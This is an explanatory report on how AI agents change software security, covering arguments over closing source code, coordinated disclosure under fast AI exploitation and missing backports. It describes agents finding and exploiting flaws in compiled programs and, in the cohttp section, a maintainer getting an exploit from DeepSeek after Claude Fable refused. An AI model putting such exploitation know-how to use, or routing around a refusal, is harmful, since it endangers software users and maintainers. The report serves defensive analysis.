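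Most of the firms that publish these reports also sell protection, so they benefit if readers believe that attackers have powerful AI and that defenders need it too. Google announced its November findings in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which also promotes Google's AI defence product. GreyNoise's account of PaperCut includes an invitation to sign up for its service. Anthropic argued in its 2025 report that the abilities behind the espionage campaign also make Claude crucial for defence.

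That interest is a reason to look for evidence that others can check. Outsiders could check very little of Anthropic's 2025 report because it included no technical details, such as the addresses of the attacking machines. Its 2026 report includes such details for several cases, as does GreyNoise's report. A second security firm, Blackpoint, also observed the PaperCut campaign separately. These companies also reported failures that make the attackers look less impressive, including the false claims of success and the 12 networks out of hundreds.

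Government bodies have less commercial reason to exaggerate. According to Markovic, the FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used one freely available agent tool since at least August against organisations in finance, health care, energy and other sectors. AISI had even less reason to exaggerate because it was reporting its own mistake. It plans to have METR review the incident independently.

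## Does hiding source code protect it from AI agents?

Hiding source code probably slows AI agents down, but nobody seems to have measured how much it slows them on software that was never public. Hiding the code helps most when a company runs the software only on its own servers, and least when attackers already have a copy. Both sides of the debate over hiding code accept that agents make public code easier to attack, but they disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from being able to read it.

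### Two decisions to close

Cal.com, which makes software for booking appointments, announced on 14 April 2026 that it would stop publishing its code after five years. Pumfleet argues in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* that finding a flaw used to take a skilled hacker a lot of time, and that people never had the patience to find everything. Now, he says, anyone can have an AI search public code systematically. He compares publishing code to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". He also complains that each AI scanner finds different flaws, so a company can't tell when its code is secure.

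The case for closing source code is especially strong for a service like Cal.com, because the main program runs on the company's own servers. Without the code, an attacker has no private copy to search and has to test the live service, where the company can spot and block unusual requests.

NHS England, which runs England's health service, made a similar decision two weeks later. On 29 April it told its teams to make all their code repositories private by 11 May. Teams had one week to request an exception. According to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026), NHS England warned in the instruction that public repositories could reveal "architectural decisions, configuration detail, and contextual information" as well as code, particularly to models like Mythos.

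This is a broader argument than Cal.com's. One repository may be harmless by itself, but an agent could combine details from NHS England's many repositories to work out how its systems fit together. A spokesperson said the restriction was temporary while the organisation assessed the effects of AI. Saif Abed, a cybersecurity adviser, told Digital Health News that the restriction was sensible, but he expected a published assessment of the threat and a funded plan to follow.

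The warning behind the decision came from the Software Stewardship Lab, a non-profit with early access to Mythos. HSJ (2026), a health service trade publication, reports that the lab had found serious flaws in open-source software used across the NHS. One of the lab's researchers said that restricting access to code "will not improve security". Its director, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, said the flaws were not unique to the NHS. If they were in components that other organisations also publish and use, closing the NHS's own repositories would not hide them.

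### The case for staying open

Discourse, a company that makes software for online forums, replied to Cal.com within weeks. It agreed that AI had made attacks faster, and said it had used AI to find many flaws in its own code. But attackers can study a closed product through its web pages, phone app and responses to requests, while outside researchers lose access to the rest of the code. Discourse calls this "a reduction in defensive capacity".

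The Free Software Foundation Europe, a charity that campaigns for software anyone may use, study and change, made the same argument against NHS England. In the charity's *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026), Johannes Näder says private repositories only limit "who can help find and fix problems". Other public bodies also lose the chance to reuse and improve the code.

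Users of shared code can also share the cost of checking it. More than 22,000 communities run Discourse, so if one of them pays for an audit and the flaws get fixed, all of them benefit. Long before AI agents existed, the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson cited research in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* showing that firms save money by sharing security information, and that the biggest spenders save the most. He also points out that each user has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay. The users together then do too little checking, although the total still grows with the number of users.

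AI makes that drawback less serious because one user can now afford to pay for a scan that benefits everyone. Discourse estimates that a full scan of its code would cost $2,000 at normal prices, and says it costs about $50 through a subsidised subscription. A year earlier, the company had spent tens of thousands of dollars on outside security scans. Repairs are harder to share this way because they take time from the few people who know the code well.

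Discourse also suspects that Cal.com had other motives, such as stopping competitors from copying its product or satisfying investors. Discourse offers no evidence about Cal.com in particular, and the security argument could be right whatever the motive was.

### The British government's guidance

The British government published its guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, on 14 May, three days after NHS England's deadline. The guidance says that publishing code only modestly reduces attackers' uncertainty. Hiding the code doesn't fix either of what the government considers the main risks: weaknesses in the systems themselves, such as unpatched flaws and unsafe settings, and departments that can't repair them quickly.

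Departments should therefore keep publishing code by default. A department that closes some code has to explain how publishing it could realistically lead to harm, keep the exception narrow, give it an end date, and have it reapproved periodically.

The government also sets a minimum standard for any system that the public can reach:

- A named person or team owns the code and has a plan for maintaining it.
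- Outsiders can report flaws to an address that somebody reads.
- Automatic tools look for leaked credentials, known flaws and outdated dependencies.
- The department has deadlines for fixing serious flaws and can show that it meets them.
- The design is secure from the start, for example by giving each user and program only the access it needs.
- Staff clearly mark and archive code that nobody maintains, and either shut down any service that still uses it or give that service an owner.

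A department can use the exception only for code that already meets this standard. Otherwise, it could use poor maintenance as an excuse for secrecy. If a department can't maintain a system safely, it has to find the staff or retire the system.

The government gives several reasons for being strict. Teams may feel less urgency about fixing flaws they think nobody can see. Private code also tends to diverge from what other teams use, which makes it harder to publish again later. And if one department closes all its code because of "AI", others can easily use the same argument.

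Unlike the government's rule, NHS England's rule required teams to justify keeping a repository open, whatever it contained. Terence Eden, who used to work on open-source policy for the NHS, argues in *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026) that most of the repositories could not realistically cause a security incident, because they hold things like data sets, guidance, research tools and designs for web pages. Under the government's rule, NHS England could have kept those public and closed only the few that carried a specific risk.

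The weakest part of the guidance is the word "modestly", because the government cites no test that compares agents with and without source code. It attributes its view of the main risks to user research. The advice would still be sound if the effect were somewhat larger, since departments need to repair flaws quickly either way, but a much larger effect would justify more exceptions.

### What happened at the NHS

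NHS England kept closing repositories. OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026), a guest article for an open-source security foundation, gives counts of closed repositories for 17 May that range from nearly 200 to more than 850, depending on the source. It criticises NHS England for publishing no analysis of the threat. It also says the government's guidance had so little effect because NHS England has considerable independence and the government enforces its digital standards inconsistently.

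Six months later there was still no sign of a reversal. *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026) reports that four NHS-related organisations had withdrawn roughly one third of their repositories since May. At least 152 repositories had disappeared from their public addresses since the start of September alone. They included code for primary care, vaccination and screening, and code that analysts use to produce health statistics.

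Näder's organisation campaigns against such closures, and some repositories missing from their old addresses may have moved elsewhere. But even a somewhat lower figure would be hard to reconcile with a temporary measure. Nobody seems to have published evidence on whether the closures prevented any attacks.

### Do copies survive?

Closing a repository doesn't remove the copies that other people have made. Eden says he helped to back up every NHS repository, and the licences allow anyone to republish the code. The government warns that researchers or attackers may have copied even obscure projects. Eden also says that Mythos may have memorised the code during training. A model's memory of a little-known program is probably incomplete, though, so a complete copy would be far more useful to an attacker.

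Earlier copies of the source code become less useful as the program changes. An old copy is enough to find flaws that survive for decades, like the one in OpenBSD. But Anderson notes that experienced testers expect to find most flaws in recently added code, which an old copy does not contain. Closure therefore mainly protects the code that developers write afterwards. This weakens the case for NHS England's original plan, because outside copies stay almost accurate during a short closure.

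Cal.com's case was different because its live service had already diverged from its public code, according to It's FOSS, a news site about open-source software. Programmers had rewritten important parts, including those that handle logins and customer data. Old copies of the public code are therefore less useful to attackers targeting the live service. Cal.com also gave up less outside review than its announcement might suggest, because outsiders already couldn't see some of the most sensitive code. The company still publishes a version for hobbyists, called Cal.diy, and hopes to reopen the rest one day.

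### How well agents work without the source

Customers who install a closed-source program receive it in compiled form, as instructions for the computer. Compiling removes the programmers' comments and usually many of the names that explain what each part does. Specialists have long been able to reconstruct some of this by hand, but the work is slow.

AI agents can now find many vulnerabilities in compiled software without its source code. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) tested agents on 20 Windows components that contained 64 vulnerable functions. The researchers' agent, SLYP, found all 64. Among general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex found 61 and Anthropic's Claude Code found 49. The best conventional tool found at most 35 and raised many false alarms.

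Proving the flaws was harder. SLYP produced a working proof of concept in 67.5% of cases, while the two general agents produced none until the researchers gave them SLYP's tools. Lee and colleagues also used SLYP to find 39 previously unknown flaws in Windows and received $203,000 in rewards for them.

The test made the search easier by giving SLYP a list of the functions that an outsider could reach and a description of the type of mistake to look for. Because the agents never had the source code for comparison, the test also can't show how much its absence mattered. Still, the test shows that keeping source code secret is weak protection for a program that attackers can download.

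Anthropic reports similar results for Mythos Preview. The model reconstructs plausible source code from a compiled program, then looks for flaws in the reconstruction and checks them against the original program. It found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems this way, including some that let an attacker take over a phone. Anthropic gives examples but no success rate.

Very few studies have tested the same agent on the same software with and without the source code. The clearest published comparison comes from XBOW, a company that sells AI security testing. In *GPT-5.5*, Ziegler (2026) describes a benchmark of open-source applications with known flaws. Overall, OpenAI's GPT-5 missed 40% of the flaws and the newer GPT-5.5 missed 10%. GPT-5.5 did better without the source code than GPT-5 did with it. With the source code, GPT-5.5 did so well that the benchmark was no longer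 useful for measuring progress.

Both sides can cite this result. Source code still gave GPT-5.5 a large advantage, as Cal.com would expect. But a company that had closed its code to hold off attackers using GPT-5 would have lost that protection one model generation later, when the attackers switched to GPT-5.5.

The comparison may also overstate how well agents perform without source code. All the applications were open source, so GPT-5.5's training data may have included their code even when XBOW withheld it in the test. A fair test would need software that had never been public and the owner's permission to show the code to only one group of agents.

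Other evidence is less direct. In May 2026 XBOW (2026) tested Mythos Preview both on reading source code and on working with live systems. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) quotes XBOW's verdict that the model was "extremely powerful for source code audits" but less powerful at confirming that an exploit works. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) gave models the source code when they had to judge whether single functions were vulnerable, but not when they had to attack whole web applications. Because the tasks differed, the difference between the two scores doesn't show how much the source code helped.

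Web applications are partly open because some of their code runs in the visitor's browser, where anyone can read it. Developers can make that code harder to understand. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automatically rewrote 40 real applications so that they behaved the same but misled agents. Four agents found 52% to 61% fewer flaws in the rewritten versions. Claude Code found every flaw in the originals and still found 45% of them after the rewrite.

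That is a substantial reduction, and the rewritten programs took only 11% longer to run. But Tian and colleagues assume that the attacker has no copy of the original, which isn't true for open-source projects or for closed ones whose code has leaked. The rewriting would also hinder honest researchers who had only the published version.

Hiding source code should help most with programs that run on a server. An attacker can't download the program that runs Cal.com's service and reconstruct its source code, and each test leaves a trace in the company's records. Discourse is right that agents can also find flaws by sending requests to a running service, but it doesn't say how many flaws they miss or how often the owner would notice the agents before they found one.

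### Do outside reviewers find enough?

Publishing source code is worth the risk only if people who would report a flaw read the code. Sometimes they do. The Software Stewardship Lab warned NHS England about flaws in software it relied on, and ControlPlane found problems in two-thirds of the British public-sector codebases it examined. Discourse says hundreds of outside developers have contributed security fixes.

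One of Discourse's monthly releases fixed 50 security issues found with AI. This is weaker evidence for keeping code public than it seems, because Discourse says its own team ran the scans, and a closed-source company could run the same scans on its private code. Discourse argues that a company will look for flaws sooner if it expects attackers to read its code. This is plausible, though a careful company could feel the same urgency about private code that might leak.

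Discourse also says that in 13 years it has seen no evidence that openness made it less secure. Eden similarly says that publishing the code of the NHS's Covid contact-tracing app caused no security incidents, even though millions of people had installed the app. Almost all of that experience comes from before agents could search code well, so it is weak evidence in the 2026 dispute.

Outsiders may still be valuable because they search differently. If each AI scanner finds different flaws, a company that uses only one will miss many of them and would benefit from a wider group of reviewers, although Pumfleet treats the disagreement between scanners as a reason to close the code. According to Anderson, human testers also find different flaws, and when software seems reliable after one person has tested it for a long time, the next tester quickly finds new ones.

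However, more reports do not help a project that can't act on them. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Discourse itself has paused its rewards for reports because AI has made flaws so easy to find that the company struggles to judge claims fairly. Openness therefore seems to suit projects that can fix flaws quickly, and to be riskier for small projects where attackers' agents can read the code but nobody has time to fix it.

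### Kerckhoffs's principle

The dispute goes back to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that an army should assume the enemy knows how its cipher works, so the cipher's security can depend only on the key. This became known as Kerckhoffs's principle. An army can replace a stolen key in a day, but replacing the whole cipher may take years.

Supporters of open code apply the same idea to software. They say a booking service should keep its passwords and keys secret but remain safe even if everyone can read the program. They call the alternative "security through obscurity", meaning protection that fails as soon as someone finds out how the system works.

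Kerckhoffs's principle has become more important as a rule for designers because agents make hidden designs easier to discover. But it doesn't settle whether Cal.com should publish its code. A program with an undiscovered flaw already falls short of the principle, and hiding the code may delay an attack until someone repairs the flaw. The principle also doesn't imply that publishing a flawed program makes it safer, since that depends on whether attackers or defenders find the flaw first.

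### Anderson's argument

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson tried to answer mathematically whether hiding source code protects it. His argument starts from a pattern that engineers had observed in large programs, where testers find the obvious flaws first and each further flaw takes longer to find. After *t* hours of testing and repair, new flaws appear at a rate of about *K/t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. Doubling the testing time therefore roughly halves the rate.

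Suppose hiding the source makes every flaw λ times harder to find. Attackers slow down by a factor of λ. But if the testers also lack the source, they slow down by the same factor and leave more flaws for the attackers. The two effects cancel out, and the rate is still *K/t*.

In an example with invented numbers, testers spend 10,000 hours on a program, *K* is 1, and λ is 4, which is within the range of 3 to 5 that Anderson cites for mature systems.

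| Who can read the source | Hours an attacker needs, on average, to find a flaw |
|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 10,000 |
| Neither | 10,000 |
| Testers only | 40,000 |
| Attackers only | 2,500 |

The first two rows show Anderson's result that open and closed systems are equally secure under ideal conditions. The third is more like a company such as Cal.com, whose staff can always read the code. The last resembles a public project that nobody checks, where users notice only the flaws they happen to encounter while attackers read all the code.

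Anderson thought a company would gain only a small advantage from limiting source code access to its staff. It might have a few dozen testers with the source, but tens of thousands of outside users would try the product without it. The users' combined effort would soon outweigh the testers', even if each user worked far less efficiently.

AI agents weaken this reply. A company can now run thousands of agents on its own private code, so its internal testing may be a large share of the total. If it also fixes what they find, it may gain the advantage shown in the third row. Open projects can use agents too, and may have more people willing to run them, but attackers can read the same code.

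Anderson never claimed that real systems meet the conditions of his model, which assumes that people find flaws at random and fix them immediately. Real attackers can concentrate on one neglected part of a program, while defenders have to protect all of it. Attackers also have an advantage because they need only one flaw. In Anderson's extreme case, a program has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker would need about 1,000 hours to find one of them. A defender who spent a million hours would find only about a thousand, and so would have very little chance of having fixed the one the attacker uses.

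### When one side gets agents first

The model also assumes that both sides search equally well, which won't be true if one side gets better agents first. Anderson warned that his formula holds only once testing has settled into a steady state, and that temporary effects might matter more in practice.

In the example, suppose attackers get an agent that searches ten times faster than the earlier testers. On open code, they need 1,000 hours to find a flaw instead of 10,000. The defenders can restore the old level of security by using the same agent for 9,000 hours and fixing everything it finds. If only the defenders can read the code, and λ is still 4, attackers need 4,000 hours while the defenders catch up.

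This is the best argument for closing code temporarily. A temporary closure gives defenders time, and it does little harm if the code is open again before outside reviewers lose interest. But λ may be smaller for agents than for people, since agents are good at working with compiled programs. If λ were 1.5, attackers would need 1,500 hours instead of 4,000.

Defenders can also get a better agent before attackers do. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders before anyone else could use it, and the Software Stewardship Lab had access early enough to warn NHS England. While defenders have the better agent, more of them can use it on code that is open, so closing the code then gives up some of the benefit. The advantage lasts only until attackers get a comparable model, and it does little for projects that were not selected for early access.

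A thousand agents could finish the 9,000 hours of searching in nine hours, if the owner could afford them, but the repairs would take much longer. Discourse says it can install a fix on every forum it hosts within hours, so it could probably catch up quickly even while its code is public. An organisation that takes months to fix a flaw might gain more from secrecy at first, but its agents would keep finding flaws faster than its staff could repair them.

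## Can flaws still be disclosed safely when a hint is enough?

Even a project that publishes all its code has to keep unfixed flaws secret for a while. Secrecy still works if the project prepares the fix in private and users can install it as soon as anyone else can read it. But many open-source projects write and review their fixes in public. They used to have days or weeks before an attacker was likely to notice. Now they may have much less, although the best-known example comes from a single maintainer.

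### How coordinated disclosure works

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw and the people who maintain the software agree on when to make it public. The process usually has five steps:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainers or a security team.
2. The maintainers check the report, work out which versions have the flaw, and agree on an embargo with the finder.
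3. They write and test a fix.
4. They release a new version that contains the fix.
5. They publish an advisory with a CVE number, usually at the same time.

The OCaml security team, which handles reports about software written in the programming language OCaml, promises to acknowledge a report within three working days. Its embargoes usually last 90 days.

In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) describes the bargain behind these steps. The finder gives the maintainers valuable information and keeps it secret while they work, and in return the maintainers respond quickly and credit the finder. Valsorda used to teach this to new members of the security team for Go, another programming language. He now thinks AI has undermined the bargain, because maintainers and attackers can both ask a model to look for the same flaws.

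Disclosure can still go smoothly when AI finds the flaws. Claude Mythos found 16 in HTTP.jl, a component that programs use to send and receive web traffic, and Anthropic reported them privately. The Julia Security team's *Security PSA* announced the advisories together with a version that fixed all 16. Attackers could start studying the flaws that day, but users could already install the fixed version.

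### Why open projects leak early

Outsiders usually can't see a fix to closed software until the update is released. An open-source project often posts the proposed fix in its public repository first, so that other developers can review it. Once they approve the fix, it goes into the main code and reaches users in the next release.

Suppose the invoicing team posts its two added lines on a Monday and releases version 3.2 two weeks later. For those two weeks, anyone can read the fix, but customers who rely on ordinary releases can't install it. The patch gap begins when the lines are posted, and these customers can do nothing to shorten it.

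Projects accepted this risk partly because few people were watching. An attacker had to notice the change among many others, recognise that it concerned security, and work out how to exploit the flaw, and an agent can do all three.

### Ten minutes

In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes how this happened to him in August 2026. He is a computer scientist at Cambridge who helps maintain OCaml and cohttp, a web server component. He had received a private report of a path traversal flaw in cohttp, found using Claude Fable, an Anthropic model. Such a flaw can let an outsider reach files outside the folder a website is supposed to share.

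Madhavapeddy posted a proposed fix publicly so that more people would look at it. He says this stage normally takes a few days, and that a release within a week or two is reasonable. About ten minutes after he posted it, his website began receiving requests made to attempt the same kind of trick. He released the fixed version on 22 August.

Before studying the fix in detail, he had also tested whether a hint was enough by pointing an agent at the affected code and telling it roughly what kind of mistake to look for. Claude Fable refused, but DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws. His agent wrote an exploit in less than a minute, and he tried it on a local server. He concluded that anyone who had heard roughly what the flaw was about could have exploited it well before the fix was public.

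Similar probes might have arrived that day anyway, because path traversal is an old and common type of flaw and ordinary scanners test websites for it all the time. The timing suggests that someone was watching the repository, but it doesn't prove that an AI sent the requests, since a simple script could watch for changes and send a standard set of probes. The probes also don't mean that anyone got in.

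The agent's result is more convincing because Madhavapeddy controlled the test. But his agent had more than a rumour to go on, because he told it both what to look for and where. He also didn't report how the same agent did on the same code without a hint, a comparison Fang and colleagues made in 2024.

The case is one maintainer's experience with one flaw, but later events make his reading of it more plausible, especially Google's November report on exploit_agent, which worked automatically from new patches. Madhavapeddy lists other fast cases from 2026, including one in which attackers tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a programming tool, nine hours after the advisory appeared and with no public proof of concept available.

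### What Google's figures show

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares January to August 2026 with 2025. Google counts a flaw as a zero-day only if attackers exploited it before its maker knew about it. Reports of new flaws of all kinds rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

| Exploited flaws per month, on average | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
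|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Unknown flaws (zero-days) | 8 | 11 |
| Known flaws (n-days), by subtraction | about 2.5 | about 7 |

In total, Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to The Record, a security news site. Known flaws account for more than half of the increase. Their monthly number nearly tripled from a low base. Exploited unknown flaws rose from eight to 11 a month, an increase of more than a third, although *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) calls this rise marginal.

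The pattern is consistent with attackers now using AI to work backwards from patches and notices. Google says only that this "is possible", because its counts cover which flaws attackers exploited, not which tools they used. The number of newly published flaws also doubled during the year, giving attackers many more known flaws to choose from. That would be a simpler explanation for part of the rise.

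In Google's best example, an AI agent from the security firm Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software without human guidance. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups had joined within seven days. The case shows how quickly attackers can use a notice, but the AI was working for the defenders. Google describes the confirmed exploitation of AI-discovered flaws as an early indicator, not yet an established trend.

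The security firm VulnCheck reached a less alarming conclusion in July. It found that attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws discovered by AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. VulnCheck also counted nearly 500 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, more than three times Google's total for a longer period. Because the two companies count so differently, the trend within each set of figures is more informative than the totals.

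Measures of how quickly attacks follow disclosure differ even more:

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Google's M-Trends report, average | about 63 days (2018–19) | −7 days |
| Zero Day Clock, average | 21.5 days (2025) | −8 hours (July 2026) |
| VulnCheck, median time from CVE record to its list of exploited flaws | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |

The first row comes from Madhavapeddy and the second from IT Brief New Zealand. An average can fall below zero because some attacks begin before the flaw is public. Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks these times, reports that more than 80% of attacks do. The negative averages, now a popular argument against embargoes, are weak evidence of how much hints help attackers, since an attacker who already knows about a flaw doesn't need a notice or a patch to find it. VulnCheck's median is more relevant. It fell by a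 third but is still more than two months.

### A long embargo at PHP

A long embargo is also risky, because attackers who find the flaw in the meantime can use it until the fix arrives. PHP, which runs a large share of the world's websites, faced this problem in 2026. Two of its flaws, both rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity, could let someone without an account run code on a web server under the right conditions. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that work on one of them had been slow for months because the project makes decisions by consensus and has too few specialists.

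| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes early because of a leak |
| 23 October | Another serious flaw becomes public without a fix |
| 19 November | PHP fixes seven more critical flaws |

InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes the attempt on 17 October, which means that somebody outside the embargo had probably already heard about the problem or found it independently. The leak came later, one day before the planned disclosure, according to Poireault's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (2026).

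The embargo probably still helped website owners, although it didn't stop every attacker and they had no fix while it lasted. The public record shows one attempt before the release and many exploits after it, most of them broken. If PHP had announced the flaws months earlier, attackers would have had months to improve those exploits.

Without an embargo, a flaw can become public weeks before it is fixed. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the flaw made public on 23 October was due to be fixed in PHP's November updates, almost four weeks later.

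The project also had reason not to rush, because one of the seven flaws it fixed in November resulted from an incomplete October fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). In *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the PHP Foundation asks the organisations that depend on PHP to help keep its security work going. The foundation is also changing how the project makes security decisions.

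### Fixes that never reach a release

Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw in a project's main code but forget to add the fix to the version people install. Most projects support one or more released versions while the next one is in development, and maintainers have to copy each security fix into all of them, which developers call backporting. If the invoicing team added the missing check only to version 4, customers on version 3 would stay vulnerable even if they installed every update.

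Roi Nisimi of Orca Security found many such gaps in well-known projects. In Bressers' interview *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (2026), Nisimi says the maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability, and the public record of the change often mentioned a security advisory. An attacker therefore doesn't need to guess which changes matter. The flaw's description and fix may both be public while the latest release still contains the flaw.

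Nisimi blames a lack of staff and good automation more than secrecy. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, so one of them has to decide where each fix should go. Small teams prefer to spend their time on features. Some set up a tool to copy fixes automatically and then forget to use it, or don't notice that it has stopped working.

He says his scans have produced thousands of results. Some may be harmless, since an older version doesn't always contain the mistake that the fix corrects. A missing fix is worse than a slow release in one respect, because nobody is working to end the exposure. An administrator who has installed the latest version has good reason to think the system is safe.

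Comparing every security fix with every supported version is dull work that people tend to skip, but a maintainer can have an agent do it as easily as an attacker can.

### More reports than maintainers can handle

Faster fixes depend on maintainers, many of whom are volunteers who now receive far more reports than before. According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week, and some now receive hundreds at once. Each report takes two to eight hours of a maintainer's time, so a hundred reports would take one person five to 20 weeks of full-time work.

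At first most of this work was wasted. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports he received in 2025 were legitimate. He closed the project's reward programme. A month later he began accepting reports again, but stopped paying for them to give people less reason to send in whatever an AI produced.

By August 2026 Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage, had a different problem. He had received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in the previous month. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) quotes him as saying that about 75% contained something that needed attention. Two projects are too few to show a trend, but they fit the improvement in AI-written reports since 2025. Better reports can mean more work, because a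 maintainer can close a false report after checking it, while a real one also needs a fix, a test, a release and a notice.

GitHub also used to assign a CVE number to one of Craig-Wood's advisories in two or three days, but by August it took three to four weeks. He now releases fixes with a note that the number is pending. An attacker can study such a fix immediately, but a company whose scanner looks for CVE numbers may not learn for weeks that it needs the update.

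### Shorter embargoes, or none

In April 2026 developers discussed the problem on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large projects, had suggested making some reports public as soon as they arrived. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) explains why. His projects already limited embargoes to 90 days, but they had so many reports to handle in private that accidents were breaking the embargoes anyway. Developers were also giving secret reports to public AI services for help with fixes. If the reports were public, the whole community could help.

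His colleagues gave three arguments for embargoes. Some AI companies promise business customers that their models won't learn from what the customers type. New information took about six months to reach a public model, longer than any of the embargoes. And AI services were slow and expensive, so saying anyone could find the same flaw with AI amounted to saying anyone could find any flaw with enough time and money.

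The last argument is weaker now that a company like Discourse can scan all its code cheaply. But the colleagues had a reasonable concern, because an attacker's scans may still miss the flaw. Stanley decided to keep embargoes for the cases that need them.

Valsorda goes further and argues that secrecy matters much less now that attackers can ask their own model. His argument doesn't fit well with Madhavapeddy's experience, though people often cite both as reasons to abandon embargoes. If attackers could easily find every flaw unaided, a hint would add nothing. Madhavapeddy complains that a hint adds a great deal, which is a reason to keep the flaw secret and guard it more carefully. The experiments with and without descriptions support him on this point. Valsorda's argument is stronger for flaws that are easy to find, but nobody can reliably tell which those are.

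Curl chose a compromise in October 2026. It asks people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, like ordinary bugs, and only more serious ones in private. The maintainers add each fix to the main code as soon as it works, and publish the CVE record and advisory with the next release. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) recommends a similar approach for other projects because volunteers don't have time to handle an embargo for every minor flaw. He admits that he is speculating about the effects. OCaml also asks for private reports of high-impact flaws and public reports of minor ones.

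This does help an attacker who watches the repository, because the attacker can read the report before curl's users get the official notice. The first judgement of severity may also be wrong. And minor flaws can add up, as the Julia team said of the 16 in HTTP.jl, none of which was especially serious by itself. But if a project can't keep up with its reports, minor flaws may otherwise take up the time it needs for the dangerous ones.

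Even a very short embargo can be useful if everyone respects it. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, Space Rogue (2026) describes a November case in which his employer, the security company Semgrep, learned about a serious flaw less than a day before the planned announcement. Semgrep had enough time to add protection to its product and write to its customers. Then another security company published a blog post roughly six hours early, before the software's maker had released the patch.

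### Faster releases

Madhavapeddy wants projects to patch and release faster, as InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) also reports. If the invoicing team released version 3.2 an hour after posting the fix, attackers would have a one-hour head start instead of two weeks.

Google can do this with Chrome because it controls how the browser updates. Madhavapeddy points out that the maintainers of OCaml don't control the machines that run their software. A component like cohttp sits inside other people's programs, and each program may need its own new version before the fix reaches its users. After the PHP release, administrators spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fixed version, and how to tell whether it had been installed.

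Less testing also means more mistakes. If an update breaks websites, administrators learn to wait before installing the next one. An incomplete fix shows attackers where to look and leaves the flaw exploitable. Fast releases therefore suit projects with good automatic tests, which are often the ones that already have enough staff.

### Less revealing notices

A project could also disclose less, either by describing a security fix as routine maintenance or by publishing an advisory that gives the affected versions but leaves out the details until most users have updated. For closed software this can slow attackers a little, but they can still compare the old program with the new one.

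Withholding details protects open-source software less, because anyone can read the fix. The agents that Ullah and colleagues tested often needed only the CVE description and the source code. To be worthwhile, withholding details would have to hinder attackers more than defenders, who use those details to decide which of the hundreds of new flaws each day to fix first. A vague notice also gives administrators less reason to interrupt their work for an update.

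Disguising a fix can also mislead the project's own maintainers. If the record of a change doesn't say that it concerns security, they may not realise they need to copy it into older versions. Bressers suggests this as one way that fixes go missing from releases.

### Private development of fixes

The remaining option is to write and review the fix in private, then publish the code, the new version and the notice together. A reader commenting under Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) summarizes Madhavapeddy as proposing both private development and continuous releases. This approach would have prevented Madhavapeddy's ten-minute problem, because the first public sign of the flaw would have been a version that users could install.

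Bressers explains that many projects find this hard because maintainers who work in secret can't use the public repository or its automatic tests, and can't ask the wider community to review the fix. They also have to remember who knows about which flaw, often for several flaws at once. He says embargoes usually leak because someone forgot one of the many steps. Even large companies with full-time teams for this work make mistakes.

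Private work also depends on the few people who know about the flaw, and PHP's months of delay show what can happen when there aren't enough of them. Working in private therefore makes most sense for the small number of flaws that would do serious damage, provided the project can finish the fix quickly. Craig-Wood keeps about a dozen separate security fixes for rclone out of the main code until each release and then has to combine them. He considered adding them to the public code straight away, which would be easier, but has decided to keep working in private for now.

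## What reduces the risk?

Better handling of reports protects users only from flaws that somebody has reported. An attacker's agent may find an unreported flaw, or a working password that lets it in without one. The most dependable defences therefore limit the damage after an attacker gets in. Searching for flaws with AI also helps, but only if someone repairs them. Restrictions on AI models stop some attackers, but not those who switch to an open-weight model. Most of the evidence on these defences comes from individual attacks, because hardly anyone has compared similar organisations with and without a given defence.

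### Credentials that expire

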